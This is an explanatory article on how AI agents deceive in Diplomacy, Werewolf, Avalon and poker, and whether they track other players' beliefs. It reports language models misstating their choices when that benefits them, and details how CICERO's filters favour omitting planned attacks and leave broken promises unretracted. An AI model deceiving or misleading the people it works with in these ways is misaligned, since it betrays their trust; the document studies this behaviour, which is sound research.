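# Deception and belief tracking by AI agents in Diplomacy, Werewolf and other hidden-role games

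## The games, and what deception and belief tracking mean in them

People play Diplomacy, Werewolf, Mafia and Avalon mostly by talking, and in each game some players can hardly win without misleading the others. Researchers have had AI agents play these games, including purpose-built systems such as CICERO, which Meta developed to play Diplomacy with people, and, more recently, general-purpose language models that receive the rules and the conversation as text. These agents do mislead other players, but it is much harder to establish whether they do so by tracking what the others believe or by means that need no model of anyone's mind. This is partly because researchers use the words "deception" and "belief" in several senses.

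### Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer devised Diplomacy in 1954. Seven players each take one of the Great Powers of Europe before the First World War: England, France, Germany, Austria, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), the draw for countries is the only element of chance. The board has 34 supply centres, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it holds. The first power to control 18 wins, though the surviving players can agree to share a draw.

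All units are equally strong, so an army cannot push another out of a province unless a second unit gives up its own move to support the attack. Most powers start with three units and several neighbours, so players soon need one another's armies and have to negotiate for them. They have 30 minutes to talk before the first turn and 15 before each later one, usually in private groups of two or three. They may propose attacks, pass on rumours, sign treaties or say anything else, and none of it binds them. Each player then writes orders in secret, and everyone reveals them at the same moment, so the victim of a betrayal learns of it too late to react that turn.

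One of the worked examples in the Diplomacy rulebook includes a lie. Russia tells Germany that the Russian army will leave Prussia, then orders it to stay. Germany believes him and orders an army from Berlin to Prussia and a fleet from Kiel to Berlin. The Russian army blocks the German army, which blocks the German fleet, so neither German unit moves.

In Diplomacy, everyone can see the whole board and knows who plays which country. Players hide what they say in private talks and, above all, what they will order next. Lies are therefore mostly about the future, which makes them hard to count. A player whose final orders leave out a promised move has broken a commitment, but may have meant the promise and changed plans afterwards.

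### Werewolf, Mafia and their relatives

In Werewolf, also played as Mafia with gangsters instead of werewolves, each player secretly receives a role. The few werewolves know one another, while the villagers know only how many werewolves there are. At night the werewolves choose a villager to kill. By day the surviving players argue about who the werewolves are and vote to remove a suspect. The villagers win if they remove every werewolf. In SockMafia's *How to play Mafia*, the mafia win as soon as they equal the other players in number, because the others can no longer outvote them. Some versions require them to outnumber the others. Many groups add a seer, a villager who secretly learns one player's role each night.

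Such games, in which a secretly informed minority tries to avoid being identified by the majority, are called hidden-role or social deduction games. Avalon is another, but nobody dies in it. Players vote on small teams to send on quests, and each team member secretly plays a pass or a fail card. One fail card makes the quest fail, and the side that wins three quests wins the game. In the full game, one good player, Merlin, knows who is evil and has to steer the others without revealing himself, because the evil side can still win at the end by naming him. Blood on the Clocktower gives every player a character with its own ability, lets the dead keep talking, and has a moderator who may give some players false information, so honest players can spread falsehoods too.

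These games suit research on deception because the rules determine who knows what. At any moment, a researcher can write down which players know all the roles and which know only their own, and can check every claim against the record. Few conversations outside games allow this. The rules also allow lying, and players expect it, so they weigh messages warily and a plain falsehood achieves little. For example, "I'm a villager" carries almost no information, since villagers and werewolves both say it.

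The effect of a message on a wary target depends on how wary the target is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) illustrates this with an old joke about two travellers on a train from Moscow. Pavel says he is going to Pinsk. Trofim calls him a liar, saying that Pavel only said Pinsk to make him think Minsk, when he really is going to Pinsk. The supposed double bluff would have fooled someone who simply distrusted Pavel. It fails on Trofim, who distrusts him one step further, and a trusting listener would have learned the truth. This dependence is the main reason to expect that deceiving wary people takes some grasp of what they believe, although game theory also has bluffs that benefit the bluffer without any reading of the opponent.

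### What counts as deception

Under most definitions, to deceive is to cause someone to hold a false belief in a way that serves the deceiver's goal. Definitions differ on whether the deceiver must intend this. The traditional definition requires intent, and also requires that the deceiver know or believe that the belief is false. A lie deceives no one if nobody believes it. Deception also doesn't require a lie, since a person can deceive with a true statement, a uniform or a packed suitcase. Counting a werewolf's false statements can therefore overestimate or underestimate the amount of deception in a game.

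Not all philosophers accept that deception must be intentional. In an influential 1977 analysis, Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan held that a person can deceive without meaning to. Their account of lying is more demanding, because it requires the speaker to believe that the circumstances justify the hearer in taking the statement as sincere. Read strictly, that would mean that a werewolf who says "I'm a villager" to a table full of suspicious players is not lying, because she knows that nobody has good reason to take her word. The philosopher Thomas Carson called it an odd and unacceptable result that a notoriously dishonest person cannot lie to people who distrust him. Players in hidden-role games are usually speaking to people who distrust them, so anyone who reports a "lie rate" for these games is implicitly siding with Carson.

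The rival approach does not require a deceiver to have mental states. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, count an AI system as deceptive when it systematically produces false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. They think there are good arguments that some AI systems have beliefs and goals, but they do not want work on the risks to wait for philosophers to agree, so they ask whether people would call the same pattern of behaviour deceptive in a human. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, also leave out intent, because they consider it unsettled how useful it is to attribute intentions to language models. They class a message as deceptive if it contradicts what the model has grounds to know and if a credulous, rational recipient who acted on it would help the model follow its instructions.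 A message can therefore count as deceptive without fooling anybody, although the ordinary verb "deceive" implies success. This difference matters when the targets are wary.

Both approaches have borrowed from the study of animals, not always accurately. *Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) collected field reports, including one of a baboon that was being chased by another when it suddenly took up the alert posture and scanned the horizon as if it had seen a predator. The pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase. The paper defined tactical deception by its function, as an animal's use of an act from its normal repertoire in an unusual context, so that a familiar individual is likely to misinterpret the act, to the actor's advantage. Whiten and Byrne treated what the actor must represent about the other's mind as a separate question that needed separate evidence.

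In *AVCORP*, a corpus of annotated Avalon games, Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) cite Whiten and Byrne for a stricter definition, under which an agent deceives when it intentionally leads a target to form or keep a belief that the agent thinks is false. They conclude that a deceiver models the target's beliefs. This more or less follows, since it is hard to intend that someone hold a false belief without some idea of that belief. But because it follows from the definition, no experiment could have contradicted it.

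Suppose a Werewolf agent has learned over thousands of games that quickly accusing its accuser usually gets that player voted out. This is deception under Park and colleagues' functional definition, but under the traditional one it doesn't count until someone shows that the agent is trying to change the voters' beliefs and not just their votes. The traditional definition therefore makes some kind of mind modelling a requirement for deception, so a study that uses it can't test whether deception is possible without mind modelling. The functional definition is also limited, because counting the false beliefs an agent causes doesn't reveal how it caused them.

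*Catch me if you can*, a study of dodging by wild mice, summarises a scale by the psychologist Robert Mitchell that covers both. Its four levels, from lowest to highest, are fixed mimicry (a daisy whose spots resemble female bee flies), instinctive reactions, tricks learned by reward, and acts that the animal performs in order to deceive. The agent with its counter-accusation is at the third level. It therefore makes sense to use the functional definition to identify deception, and to ask separately, for each case, whether the agent deceived by tracking beliefs.

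### Three kinds of estimate in one small game

Suppose a game of Werewolf has one werewolf, Dana, and four villagers: Ben, Carla, Emil and Farah. Dana kills Farah on the first night. Removing one of the four remaining players takes three votes. If they remove a villager, Dana's next kill leaves her with only one villager, and she wins. To remove Emil, she needs both Ben and Carla to vote with her.

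Ben has to estimate who holds which role, a task called role inference. He knows that he is a villager, so he starts at one in three for each of Dana, Carla and Emil and adjusts those numbers as people talk. Many AI papers call such an estimate a "belief", or even "first-order theory of mind". Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and knowledge to others and to use this to predict or influence them. But Ben's estimate is about the game, and he could make the same kind of estimate about face-down cards. Dana doesn't need role inference because she has known every role since the start.

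Dana may need belief tracking, which means estimating what the other players believe and updating the estimate as they talk. For example, she might estimate that Ben half suspects her, Carla suspects Emil, and Ben finds Carla reliable. The most useful part is her self-suspicion estimate, which is how strongly she thinks each of the others suspects her. If Ben's suspicion is high, attacking Emil herself will look like a werewolf's diversion, so she does better to let Carla accuse him and then agree.

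Saad and colleagues separate role inference from belief tracking in their annotations. For role inference, the investigator, a good player whose job is to find the evil ones, rates their suspicion of each other player from minimal to extreme. Separate entries cover what that player believes and, if the player is strongly suspected, what they want the investigator to believe.

Dana could also manage with a response model, which predicts what a player will do in a given situation or after a given message without separately representing what that player believes. An example is "If I back Carla, Ben will vote with us." Dana could learn to make such predictions by playing many games, or by imagining being in the other player's position. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out that an animal may work out what it would do in another's situation while assuming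 nothing about the other's state of mind. Language models have read a vast amount of text in which people react to accusations, so they can presumably make many such predictions. A habit would be simpler still, such as always denying everything and accusing whoever is already unpopular, because it involves no prediction about Ben or Carla.

The same distinction applies to orders in Diplomacy. England needs only a model of how France responds to messages to predict that France will leave the Channel empty after a friendly one. If England estimates whether France still believes in the alliance, it is tracking beliefs.

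### What would tell them apart

Students of animal behaviour argued over this in the 1980s. Hans Kummer had watched a female hamadryas baboon take 20 minutes to move about two metres to a spot behind a low rock, where she groomed a young male, something the group's leader often did not tolerate. From his resting place the leader could see her back and the top of her head but not her arms. Whiten and Byrne took this to show that she was adjusting to what he could see, and so representing his point of view. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Thoughts about Thoughts* (1988), thought a purely physical notion of line of sight was enough to explain her behaviour, much as a hunting animal keeps downwind of its prey without any theory of the prey's mind. He argued that if an animal acts on the thought "if I do this, she will do that", observers should credit it with a thought about the other animal's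 mental state only when that explains the connection more economically than a learned link between the act and the response.

The objection also has some force against AI agents. In familiar situations, a response model that takes in the whole conversation so far can make the same moves as a belief tracker, so an agent's good record of deceiving people doesn't show which kind of agent it is. Bennett offered a test for a simpler question, whether an animal acts on purpose or only follows a drill. He looked for behaviour that brings about one result by many different means and in response to many different cues, and that fits no single stimulus-response rule. But an agent can pass that test and still aim only to influence what the other player does. To find out whether a werewolf tracks beliefs, a researcher could change what a listener believes and keep the rest of the game the same. Suppose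 Dana, the werewolf, knows that Ben's connection dropped while Carla was accusing Emil. If Dana tracks beliefs, she won't assume Ben heard the accusation, and will repeat it or get Carla to. An agent that only expects votes to follow accusations will carry on as if Ben had heard it.

Taylor and Bergen's experiment is a weaker test that leaves the matter open. They had 18 language models play games in which the model picks one of two choices, A or B, and sends the other player a free-form message. A false message could benefit the model in some conditions but not in others, where the players' interests coincided or the other player had already chosen. The models generally misstated their choice more often when doing so could benefit them. That is evidence against a blind habit of lying, but a response model is enough to explain it, because a player who has already chosen has no response left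 to predict.

Intervention experiments would most directly test whether deception depends on belief tracking. The claim would gain support if giving an agent a model of the other players' beliefs, and changing nothing else, made it better at surviving as a werewolf, particularly if its self-suspicion estimates also became more accurate. It would also gain support if hiding a target's beliefs from an agent made the agent less successful. A correlation is weaker evidence, because a more capable model may be better at both deceiving and answering questions about beliefs without one depending on the other.

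The claim would be weaker if agents reliably fooled wary targets while estimating those targets' beliefs no better than chance, or if a fixed script did as well as an agent with a belief model. A belief model that improved play only for villagers would not support the claim, since better role inference could explain the improvement. High rates of deception against credulous targets are weak evidence either way, because almost anything fools them.

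Asking an agent directly what the other players believe does not show conclusively whether it tracks their beliefs. The agent may answer correctly but ignore its answer when it chooses what to say, or answer badly while still adapting its messages to each listener.

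## What a deceiver needs to represent in theory

A player who wants to mislead others can choose what to say or do in at least three ways. It can follow a fixed mixed strategy, lying at random at a rate calculated beforehand, which requires knowing only the payoffs and its own secret. It can learn how people tend to respond to different messages and repeat whatever has worked in similar situations, which requires experience. Or it can plan explicitly over beliefs by estimating what the target believes, predicting how each possible message would change that, and sending the one that leaves the target with the most useful belief. Only the third method requires representing a mind, and a very small bluffing game shows how well a player can do without representing one.

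### Bluffing at a fixed rate

Suppose two players, a bettor and a caller, compete for a pot of 1 unit of money. The bettor draws a card that is certain either to win or to lose, and the caller cannot see it. The bettor can then bet 1 unit or decline. If the bettor declines, the player with the better card wins the pot. If the bettor bets, the caller can either fold and give up the pot or call by adding 1 unit, in which case the player with the better card wins everything. The bettor always bets with a winning card, since that cannot lose money. Betting with a losing card is a bluff.

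Let *q* be the share of bets that are bluffs. Calling wins 2 units against a bluff (the pot and the bet) and loses 1 against a winning card, so it earns 2*q* − (1 − *q*) = 3*q* − 1 on average. Folding earns nothing, so the caller is indifferent when *q* is one third. If the bettor bluffed less often, the caller would always fold, and the bettor would gain by bluffing more. If the bettor bluffed more often, the caller would always call, and every bluff would lose. The bettor therefore bluffs in one of every three bets.

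The caller's calling rate is the one that makes the bettor indifferent between bluffing and not bluffing. If the caller calls a share *c* of bets, a bluff wins the pot of 1 with probability 1 − *c* and loses the bet of 1 with probability *c*, for an average of (1 − *c*) − *c* = 1 − 2*c*. Not bluffing yields zero, so the bettor is indifferent when *c* is one half.

A rational caller who knows the bettor's strategy and sees a bet will also believe that the chance of a bluff is one third. The bettor's bluffing rate therefore sets the caller's belief at the exact point where calling and folding are equally good. This works on every such caller, and the bettor doesn't need to estimate what any of them is thinking. It is an odd sort of deception, since the caller's belief is correct over many hands. But when the bettor is bluffing, the caller still thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the bettor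 has the winning card, and folds the better hand half the time.

If the caller calls only 30% of the time, a bluff wins 1 unit in 70% of cases and loses 1 in the other 30%, an average gain of 0.4, so the bettor should bluff with every losing card. Suppose half the cards are winners. The one-third strategy then means bluffing with half of the losing cards, and it earns 0.75 units a hand however often the caller calls, because calling more often saves him as much on bluffs as it costs him on winning cards. Bluffing with every losing card earns 0.85 against this caller, so knowing how often he calls adds 0.1 a hand. But if he catches on and starts calling every bet, the same strategy earns only 0.5.

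The bettor knows only one number about this opponent, the 30%, which is a response model. The caller may fold so often because he thinks bluffs are rare or because he hates losing money, but the bluffs earn the same either way.

An agent does need some memory to obtain such a number. *Readable Minds* (2026) reports 20 poker experiments on language-model agents with and without memory of earlier play. Only the agents with memory based their deception on a model of their opponents. Poker expertise made that deception more precise but was not necessary. According to the paper, the agents with memory reached levels of modelling other minds up to recursive modelling, while those without memory showed none. But an agent that remembers nothing has no opponent model to base a bluff on, so this contrast was close to inevitable. A note that someone folds too often would also be enough to guide the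 bluffs.

Good fixed rates are harder to find in Werewolf. A werewolf could falsely claim to be the seer in a set share of games, but calculating the right share requires a list of possible moves and their payoffs, and in open conversation a move can be any sentence. *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system that avoids this problem by having a language model propose candidate actions and a policy trained by trial and error choose among them.

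### The case for thinking one step ahead of the target

Many theorists think deception requires more than this. One argument is that a deceiver has to make someone's false belief a step in its own plan. In *Understanding Large Language Models*, Keller and Eisenmann (2026) trace this argument to a 1983 study of children by the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner. In *Deception Analysis with Artificial Intelligence*, Sarkadi (2024) follows the communication researcher Timothy Levine in treating deception as a special case of using theory of mind.

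Saad and colleagues place the deceiver one order of theory of mind above its target. The order is the number of minds a thought passes through. If Dana the werewolf thinks "Ben suspects Emil", that is first-order. "Ben thinks I want him to suspect Emil" is second-order. If Ben takes statements at face value, Dana needs only the first thought, but if he questions her motives, she needs the second as well. Saad and colleagues add that people mostly reason at one of these two orders.

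*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) describes a planner built on this idea. In its example, a red player can see a general and considers an action that would expose its role to any blue player who knows red can see the general. The action may look innocent to a blue player who is unaware of the general, so red has to estimate what blue knows about what red can see. The planner assumes that its targets update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, that everyone knows how each role might behave, and that second-order reasoning is deep enough. MultiMind, a later Werewolf system, also combines theory of mind with planning.

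The bluffing game shows that a deceiver doesn't always have to out-think its target. The one-third strategy earns 0.75 a hand against a caller of any order, because no amount of reasoning lets the caller do better. Someone had to think about the caller's beliefs to derive the rate, but a bettor can follow it without doing so. Deeper reasoning can help when the deceiver abandons the fixed rate to exploit a particular person, but this also gives that person a way to exploit the deceiver.

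Some formal work assumes that deeper reasoning gives an advantage. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2020) models evolving populations in which players of a higher cognitive level can deceive those of a lower level and can tell whether the deception has worked. According to the paper, their advantage would probably shrink if successful deceivers had less power over their victims.

### What Sarkadi's models assume and what emerges from them

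*Modelling Deception Using Theory of Mind in Multi-Agent Systems* (Sarkadi, Panisson and colleagues, 2019) describes a deceiver, Donald, who answers questions from an interrogator, Ivan. The paper's example is abstract, so suppose instead that Ivan is asking about a used car. He believes that any car that has passed its inspection is safe, and he asks whether this one passed. Donald knows that it failed but wants Ivan to think it is safe. He keeps a list of Ivan's beliefs, adds each possible answer to it in turn, and checks what Ivan would conclude. Of the two answers, only "It passed" would lead Ivan to conclude that the car is safe.

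Before lying, Donald estimates his chance of success by multiplying Ivan's trust in him, his own skill at reading that trust, and his confidence in his picture of Ivan's beliefs. In the worked example these are 0.4, 0.8 and 0.8, which gives about 0.26. Donald wants Ivan to think the car is safe. A cautious Donald lies only if his estimate is at least 0.75, so he truthfully says that the car failed. Ivan is a sceptic who believes the opposite of what he hears unless his trust in the speaker is at least 0.75, so he concludes that the car passed and is safe. A reckless Donald, who lies if his estimate is at least 0.25, would say that the car passed, and Ivan would correctly conclude that it failed.

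Sarkadi and colleagues call the cautious Donald's accidental success "unintended deception". They did not model a Donald who tells the truth on purpose to fool a sceptic, because that takes a higher order of theory of mind.

Like Saad and colleagues' definition, the model requires theory of mind from the start, so it cannot show that deception needs theory of mind. It does show that a listener who reverses every statement is as easy to steer as one who believes every statement. A deceiver who had noticed that Ivan does the opposite of what he is told could steer him without a list of his beliefs.

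Sarkadi's later simulation, *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023), put deceivers and investigators with different levels of theory of mind into societies under evolutionary pressure. A cycle of dominance emerged in which investigators had to be one level above the deceivers to dominate them. Higher levels also affected the two groups differently. Because the levels were part of the design, the result applies to competition among agents that already model minds, and is not evidence that a deceiver without such a model would fail.

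Cycles of this kind can also arise in models whose agents have no minds. Song, Sarkadi and Han (2026), in *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception*, simulated 900 agents. Each was a deceiver, a truth-teller or an investigator, and tended to copy others who were doing better. In most of their experiments, a deceiver gains 0.1 from a truth-teller, an investigator gains 0.15 from a deceiver, and a truth-teller gains 0.25 from an investigator because it avoids the cost of checking. Each strategy therefore has an advantage over one of the others, as in rock, paper, scissors, and the population kept cycling among the three. Sarkadi, Rutherford and colleagues (2021), in *The evolution of deception*, had earlier treated deceiving in much the same way, as a strategy that spreads by imitation and has a cost that depends on mental effort, skill and the risk of giving oneself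 away.

In other models, deception emerges once agents have theory of mind. In *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind*, a buyer and a seller reason recursively about each other and care only about reward. The buyer comes to distort the signals its actions send, and the seller becomes sceptical of them. In Alon's *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, for example, the buyer feigns interest in the item it wants less, and the seller responds by ignoring the buyer's actions, so, unlike Ivan, the seller cannot be steered by reversing the signal.

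Alon argues that deception should not drive everyone to higher levels of theory of mind, because agents with too much of it see intentions in random or harmless behaviour and damage themselves. A target can also defend itself without reasoning as deeply as its deceiver. The agents in *Detecting and Deterring Manipulation in a Cognitive Hierarchy* (2024) cannot work out a deeper reasoner's intentions, but they can notice when its behaviour does not fit their predictions. They then switch to a policy fixed in advance, such as refusing all further cooperation. The threat of this deters the deeper reasoner, so an extra order of theory of mind does not guarantee successful deception.

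### Wary targets

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* that people have a set of mental mechanisms, which they called epistemic vigilance, for dealing with the risk that others will misinform them. Listeners want messages that are true and relevant, while speakers do best to say whatever will have the effect they want, true or false. If listeners believed everything, speakers could exploit them until listening was no longer worthwhile. Since people still rely on one another's word, they must be adjusting their trust fairly well. Vigilance, on this account, is incompatible only with blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking through a crowd, where people trust one another not to collide because everyone watches where the others are going.

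Some psychologists think that people believe what they hear by default. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, participants read statements about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to care whether these statements were true. When other researchers used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. Werewolf players do have reason to care whether what they hear is true, because they use it to decide whom to vote out.

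Sperber (2013) argued in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that this wariness is a large part of what keeps speakers honest. Song and colleagues' simulation of agents on a grid fits that view. When they made 13% of the agents permanent truth-tellers, who never check anything, about 85% of the rest became deceivers. When they instead made 29% permanent investigators, about 66% of the rest became truthful.

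The argument for belief tracking is that a wary listener checks a message against what he already knows, and different listeners know different things. Suppose Dana's small game had included a seer, whose identity Dana, as the werewolf, does not know. Dana claims to be the seer and says she checked Emil and found that he is a werewolf. Emil knows his own role, so he knows the accusation is false. The real seer knows that Dana is not the seer. An ordinary villager like Ben knows neither of these things and may believe her. To choose a good lie, Dana has to estimate who knows enough to contradict it and whom the others would then believe.

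But people can also be wary in simple ways. *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception* (Mascaro and Sperber, 2009) found that three-year-olds already trusted a kind speaker over a malevolent one. At about four, children also began to recognise a lie when told that the speaker meant to deceive them. A deceiver facing only the simpler kind of wariness just needs to seem kind, which it can do by habit.

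A deceiver can train against wary targets and learn what works without representing why. Lies that clash with what the listener knows fail, so an agent that adjusts to success will drift towards lies that fit, without representing what anyone knows. Top, de Weerd and colleagues call reasoning only about another player's actions zero-order theory of mind in *Cooperation, Deception and Theory of Mind in a Cyclic Game*.

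This reply is strongest when the agent has met similar situations before. Kimbrough, Robalino and Robson (2014) compared two kinds of player in a world that keeps adding new games. The naive player adapts to each game through repeated exposure, while the sophisticated player knows what opponents want. Kimbrough and colleagues argue that theory of mind is what allows efficient adjustment in such a world. However, their sophisticated player models opponents' preferences, not their beliefs.

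The same problem arises with beliefs. If each of four listeners may have heard or missed each of five statements, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of who knows what, but a belief tracker needs only 20 yes-or-no entries. A trained network can generalise without seeing every combination, and the most efficient way to do so may be to keep something like those 20 entries internally. Training against wary targets could therefore be enough to produce a belief tracker, so we cannot tell what an agent represents just from knowing how it was trained.

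### Behaviour that would separate the three ways

Suppose that in one hand of the betting game, the caller glimpses the losing card in a mirror and the bettor notices. Only the target's knowledge has changed, as when Ben's connection dropped. The three ways of choosing a bluff lead to different behaviour here, and also when the caller's habits change.

| Situation | Fixed mixed strategy | Learned link | Planning over beliefs |
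|---|---|---|---|
| The caller starts folding more often | Bluffs at the same rate | Bluffs more after enough hands | Bluffs more, at once if the reason is known |
| The caller sees the losing card in a mirror | Bluffs at the same rate | Bluffs as usual, unless it has met something similar | Does not bluff |
| There is a mirror, but the caller is looking away | Bluffs at the same rate | May avoid bluffing if it has lost money near mirrors | Bluffs as usual |

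Changing the caller's habits is enough to expose a fixed strategy, but it does not distinguish a learned link from planning very well. Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi designed a competitive game for a related purpose in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, manipulating the rewards so that players who learn from reward behave differently from players who learn by forming beliefs.

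The mirror gives a sharper test, particularly if the experimenter varies how the caller learns about the card. A friend might whisper it to the caller, or the dealer might expose it by accident. Without tracking what the caller knows, an agent would need a long list of separate links to stop bluffing in every such case and keep bluffing when the caller has learned nothing.

Keller and Eisenmann describe a test of this kind that the psychologist Tomer Ullman gave to language models in 2023. In the standard version, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so wrongly believes it holds chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent but kept the label. GPT-3.5, an early model, often passed the standard version but failed to recognise that the person could now see the popcorn. Later researchers found that many such errors arose because models did not infer that people can see into a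 transparent bag, and that stating this explicitly removed many of the errors. An experimenter must therefore ensure that the agent knows what the target has seen, because a failure may otherwise reflect poor knowledge of bags and mirrors.

An agent may also fail the test because it has an estimate but doesn't act on it. Gao and colleagues gave Werewolf agents running probabilities for each player's hidden role, and the agents' actions agreed with those probabilities only about 21% of the time.

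## What CICERO modelled about the other players

An agent's play seldom shows whether it tracks beliefs, but CICERO's designers published a description of each of its parts, so readers can check the design for a belief tracker. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a set of separately trained neural networks connected by a planning program. CICERO played 40 games in an anonymous online league between August and October 2022 and scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. The abstract describes CICERO as "inferring players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations", but in the paper's explanation of how the system works, "beliefs" means CICERO's own probabilities for what the other players will order.

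### Forecasting everyone's moves

CICERO begins each turn by predicting what all seven players, itself included, will do. It uses a language model that Meta trained on 125,261 human games from webDiplomacy to predict orders; 40,408 of those games included the players' messages. The model takes the board, the recent orders and CICERO's own conversations as input, and outputs probabilities for each player's orders. The team call these probabilities the anchor policy, and they reflect what people usually did on similar boards after similar conversations.

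On its own, the anchor is easy to fool. The supplement to the CICERO paper describes a position in which the model gave a probability of about 94% to England convoying an army to Norway. Russia then wrote, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England had agreed to nothing, but the model now gave a probability of 85% to a convoy to Belgium. In human games, people mostly send such thanks after a real agreement, and the model had learned that the two go together without learning which causes which.

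The planning step corrects for this by adding what each player stands to gain. Another network, the value model, estimates every player's expected final score, on a scale where an outright win is 1 and the average is one seventh. Meta trained it by having the system play against itself, with a penalty that kept its play close to human habits. The value model's inputs include the board and recent orders but no messages, so its estimates can reflect that France attacked England last turn, but not that France had promised not to.

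### The planning rule

The anchor and the values meet in piKL, a planning method introduced by Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*. It assumes that each player wants a high score but pays a penalty for straying from the anchor. The penalty is a number λ (lambda) times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If the other players' forecasts are held fixed, the best compromise has a simple form:

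probability of a move ∝ anchor probability × exp(value / λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the program calculates the right-hand side for every candidate move and then scales the results to add up to 1. A large λ keeps the forecast close to human habit, and a small one shifts it towards the moves with the highest expected score. An increase of λ in a move's expected score multiplies its odds by *e*, about 2.7. Since the value of a move depends on what everyone else does, the program repeats the calculation many times, adjusting each forecast to the others, and averages the results.

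Jacob and colleagues tested the method against 226 human games played without messages. With λ at 0.1, it predicted people's orders about as accurately as pure imitation, and it scored 1.4 times as much as the imitator when each played against six imitators.

Suppose CICERO is France and has promised England to stay out of the English Channel. The anchor then gives a probability of 0.9 to keeping the promise and 0.1 to attacking, and λ is 0.02. While the two moves are worth the same, the exponential terms cancel and the probability of an attack is 0.10. Germany then offers help against England, which changes the forecast of Germany's orders and makes attacking worth 0.05 more than keeping the promise. The attack now has a weight of 0.1 × exp(0.05 / 0.02), or about 1.22, against 0.9 for the promise, so its probability rises to 1.22 / 2.12, or about 0.58.

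This calculation does not include England's trust in France. The promise affects the result only as text that made one move more likely in the anchor, and a better offer from Germany can outweigh that effect.

When CICERO chooses its own orders, it takes the single move with the highest total of value + 0.003 × ln(anchor probability), rather than drawing at random from these probabilities as piKL does when it forecasts a player in France's position. The smaller λ gives the anchor much less weight. In the example, the promise is worth 0.003 × ln 9, or about 0.0066 of a game, which is less than a twentieth of an average player's final score. CICERO attacks as soon as an attack gains more than that. The team wanted the conversation to shape what CICERO expected of others more than what it did itself, and to decide its orders mainly when several moves were about equally good.

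### From a plan to a message

CICERO bases everything it writes on an "intent", which the team define as a set of planned moves for CICERO and for the player it is writing to. This is much narrower than what philosophers of lying mean by intent. CICERO's half is the move it has just chosen. For the partner's half, the program keeps moves that are at least a tenth as likely as the partner's most likely one, both in the piKL forecast and in a model of what people propose in such conversations. It then picks the one that helps CICERO most.

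A dialogue network with 2.7 billion parameters turns the intent into a message. If the intent is for CICERO's army to enter Bulgaria with the partner's support, the network might generate a request for that support and an offer of something in return.

People in the training games lied, so labelling each message with the orders its sender finally gave would have taught the network to match friendly words with plans to attack. The team instead labelled each message with the moves it implied, as predicted by a separate model. Before training that model, they removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest, judging by how likely the victim was to open the next turn with something like "you lied to me last turn". A human player's false promise to leave Holland alone was therefore labelled with a move that did so, and the network learned it as an honest message. Expert players rated unfiltered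 messages from 126 situations and found 93% consistent with CICERO's plan, compared with 76% for a network that saw neither the board nor the plan.

Sixteen classifiers then filter out nonsense, and in the league they discarded about half of the messages the network generated. Two further filters are more relevant to deception because they estimate the effect a message would have.

One of CICERO's filters checks that a message fits the plan. A model predicts CICERO's orders with and without the candidate message in the conversation, and the filter rejects the message if it makes the planned move noticeably less likely. The team tuned this filter on 1,013 messages from an early version of CICERO, 20 of which experts had marked as contradicting the plan. The filter caught 65% of those 20 but also rejected 24% of the others.

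The other filter scores messages by their strategic effect. CICERO samples eight candidates, adds each to the conversation in turn, and recomputes the piKL forecast for the recipient. It then estimates how well its planned move would do against that forecast. If the best and worst scores differ enough, which happens about 15% of the time, it drops the bottom three candidates and picks at random from the rest. The team compares this with Rock-Paper-Scissors, where a player shouldn't announce that they are about to play Rock.

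Suppose CICERO, as France, now plans to enter the Channel. A message announcing the attack would make England likely to defend, so the value filter tends to drop it. A message denying the attack would make the planned move look less likely, so the consistency filter should drop it. A message about something else, such as whether England means to fight Russia over Norway, gets through most easily. The design therefore favours omission over outright lies, but England may still have a false belief about France's next move, particularly if an earlier promise still stands.

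### How a sincere promise gets broken

CICERO recomputes its intent every time it sends or receives a message, and plays its latest intent at the end of the turn. It sent about 130 messages a game, so its plan had many chances to change after a promise. In a Reddit question-and-answer session in December 2022, the team, posting as MetaAI_Official, attributed CICERO's broken agreements to these changes, writing that it "may change its mind about what moves to make" but does not intentionally lie to mislead.

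The design supports the claim up to a point. CICERO never chooses a false statement to make someone believe it, and it has no component for doing so. But several details make its sincerity more limited than the word suggests.

Nothing prompts CICERO to take back a promise. A separate model decides whether to write to a player, based on the conversation and the board but not the current plan. Meta added rules that start a conversation in the first two years of the game, or when CICERO's initial plan for the turn includes cooperating with that player, but no rule starts one when CICERO drops a plan. The other player may learn of the change if CICERO happens to write again, but the value filter tends to block any message that would put that player on guard.

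CICERO's promises about later turns are based on even less planning. Its planner works out moves for the current turn only. For later turns, the intent contains the moves that a model imitating human players predicts. A promise such as "I'll help you into Warsaw next year" therefore reflects a prediction of how people usually continue, and CICERO will plan next year's moves from scratch.

Turns in the league lasted five minutes, so Meta ran a separate machine for the conversation with each player to let CICERO answer quickly. A message from Germany did not interrupt the machine writing to England, and CICERO could briefly keep telling England about a plan that Germany's message had already overturned.

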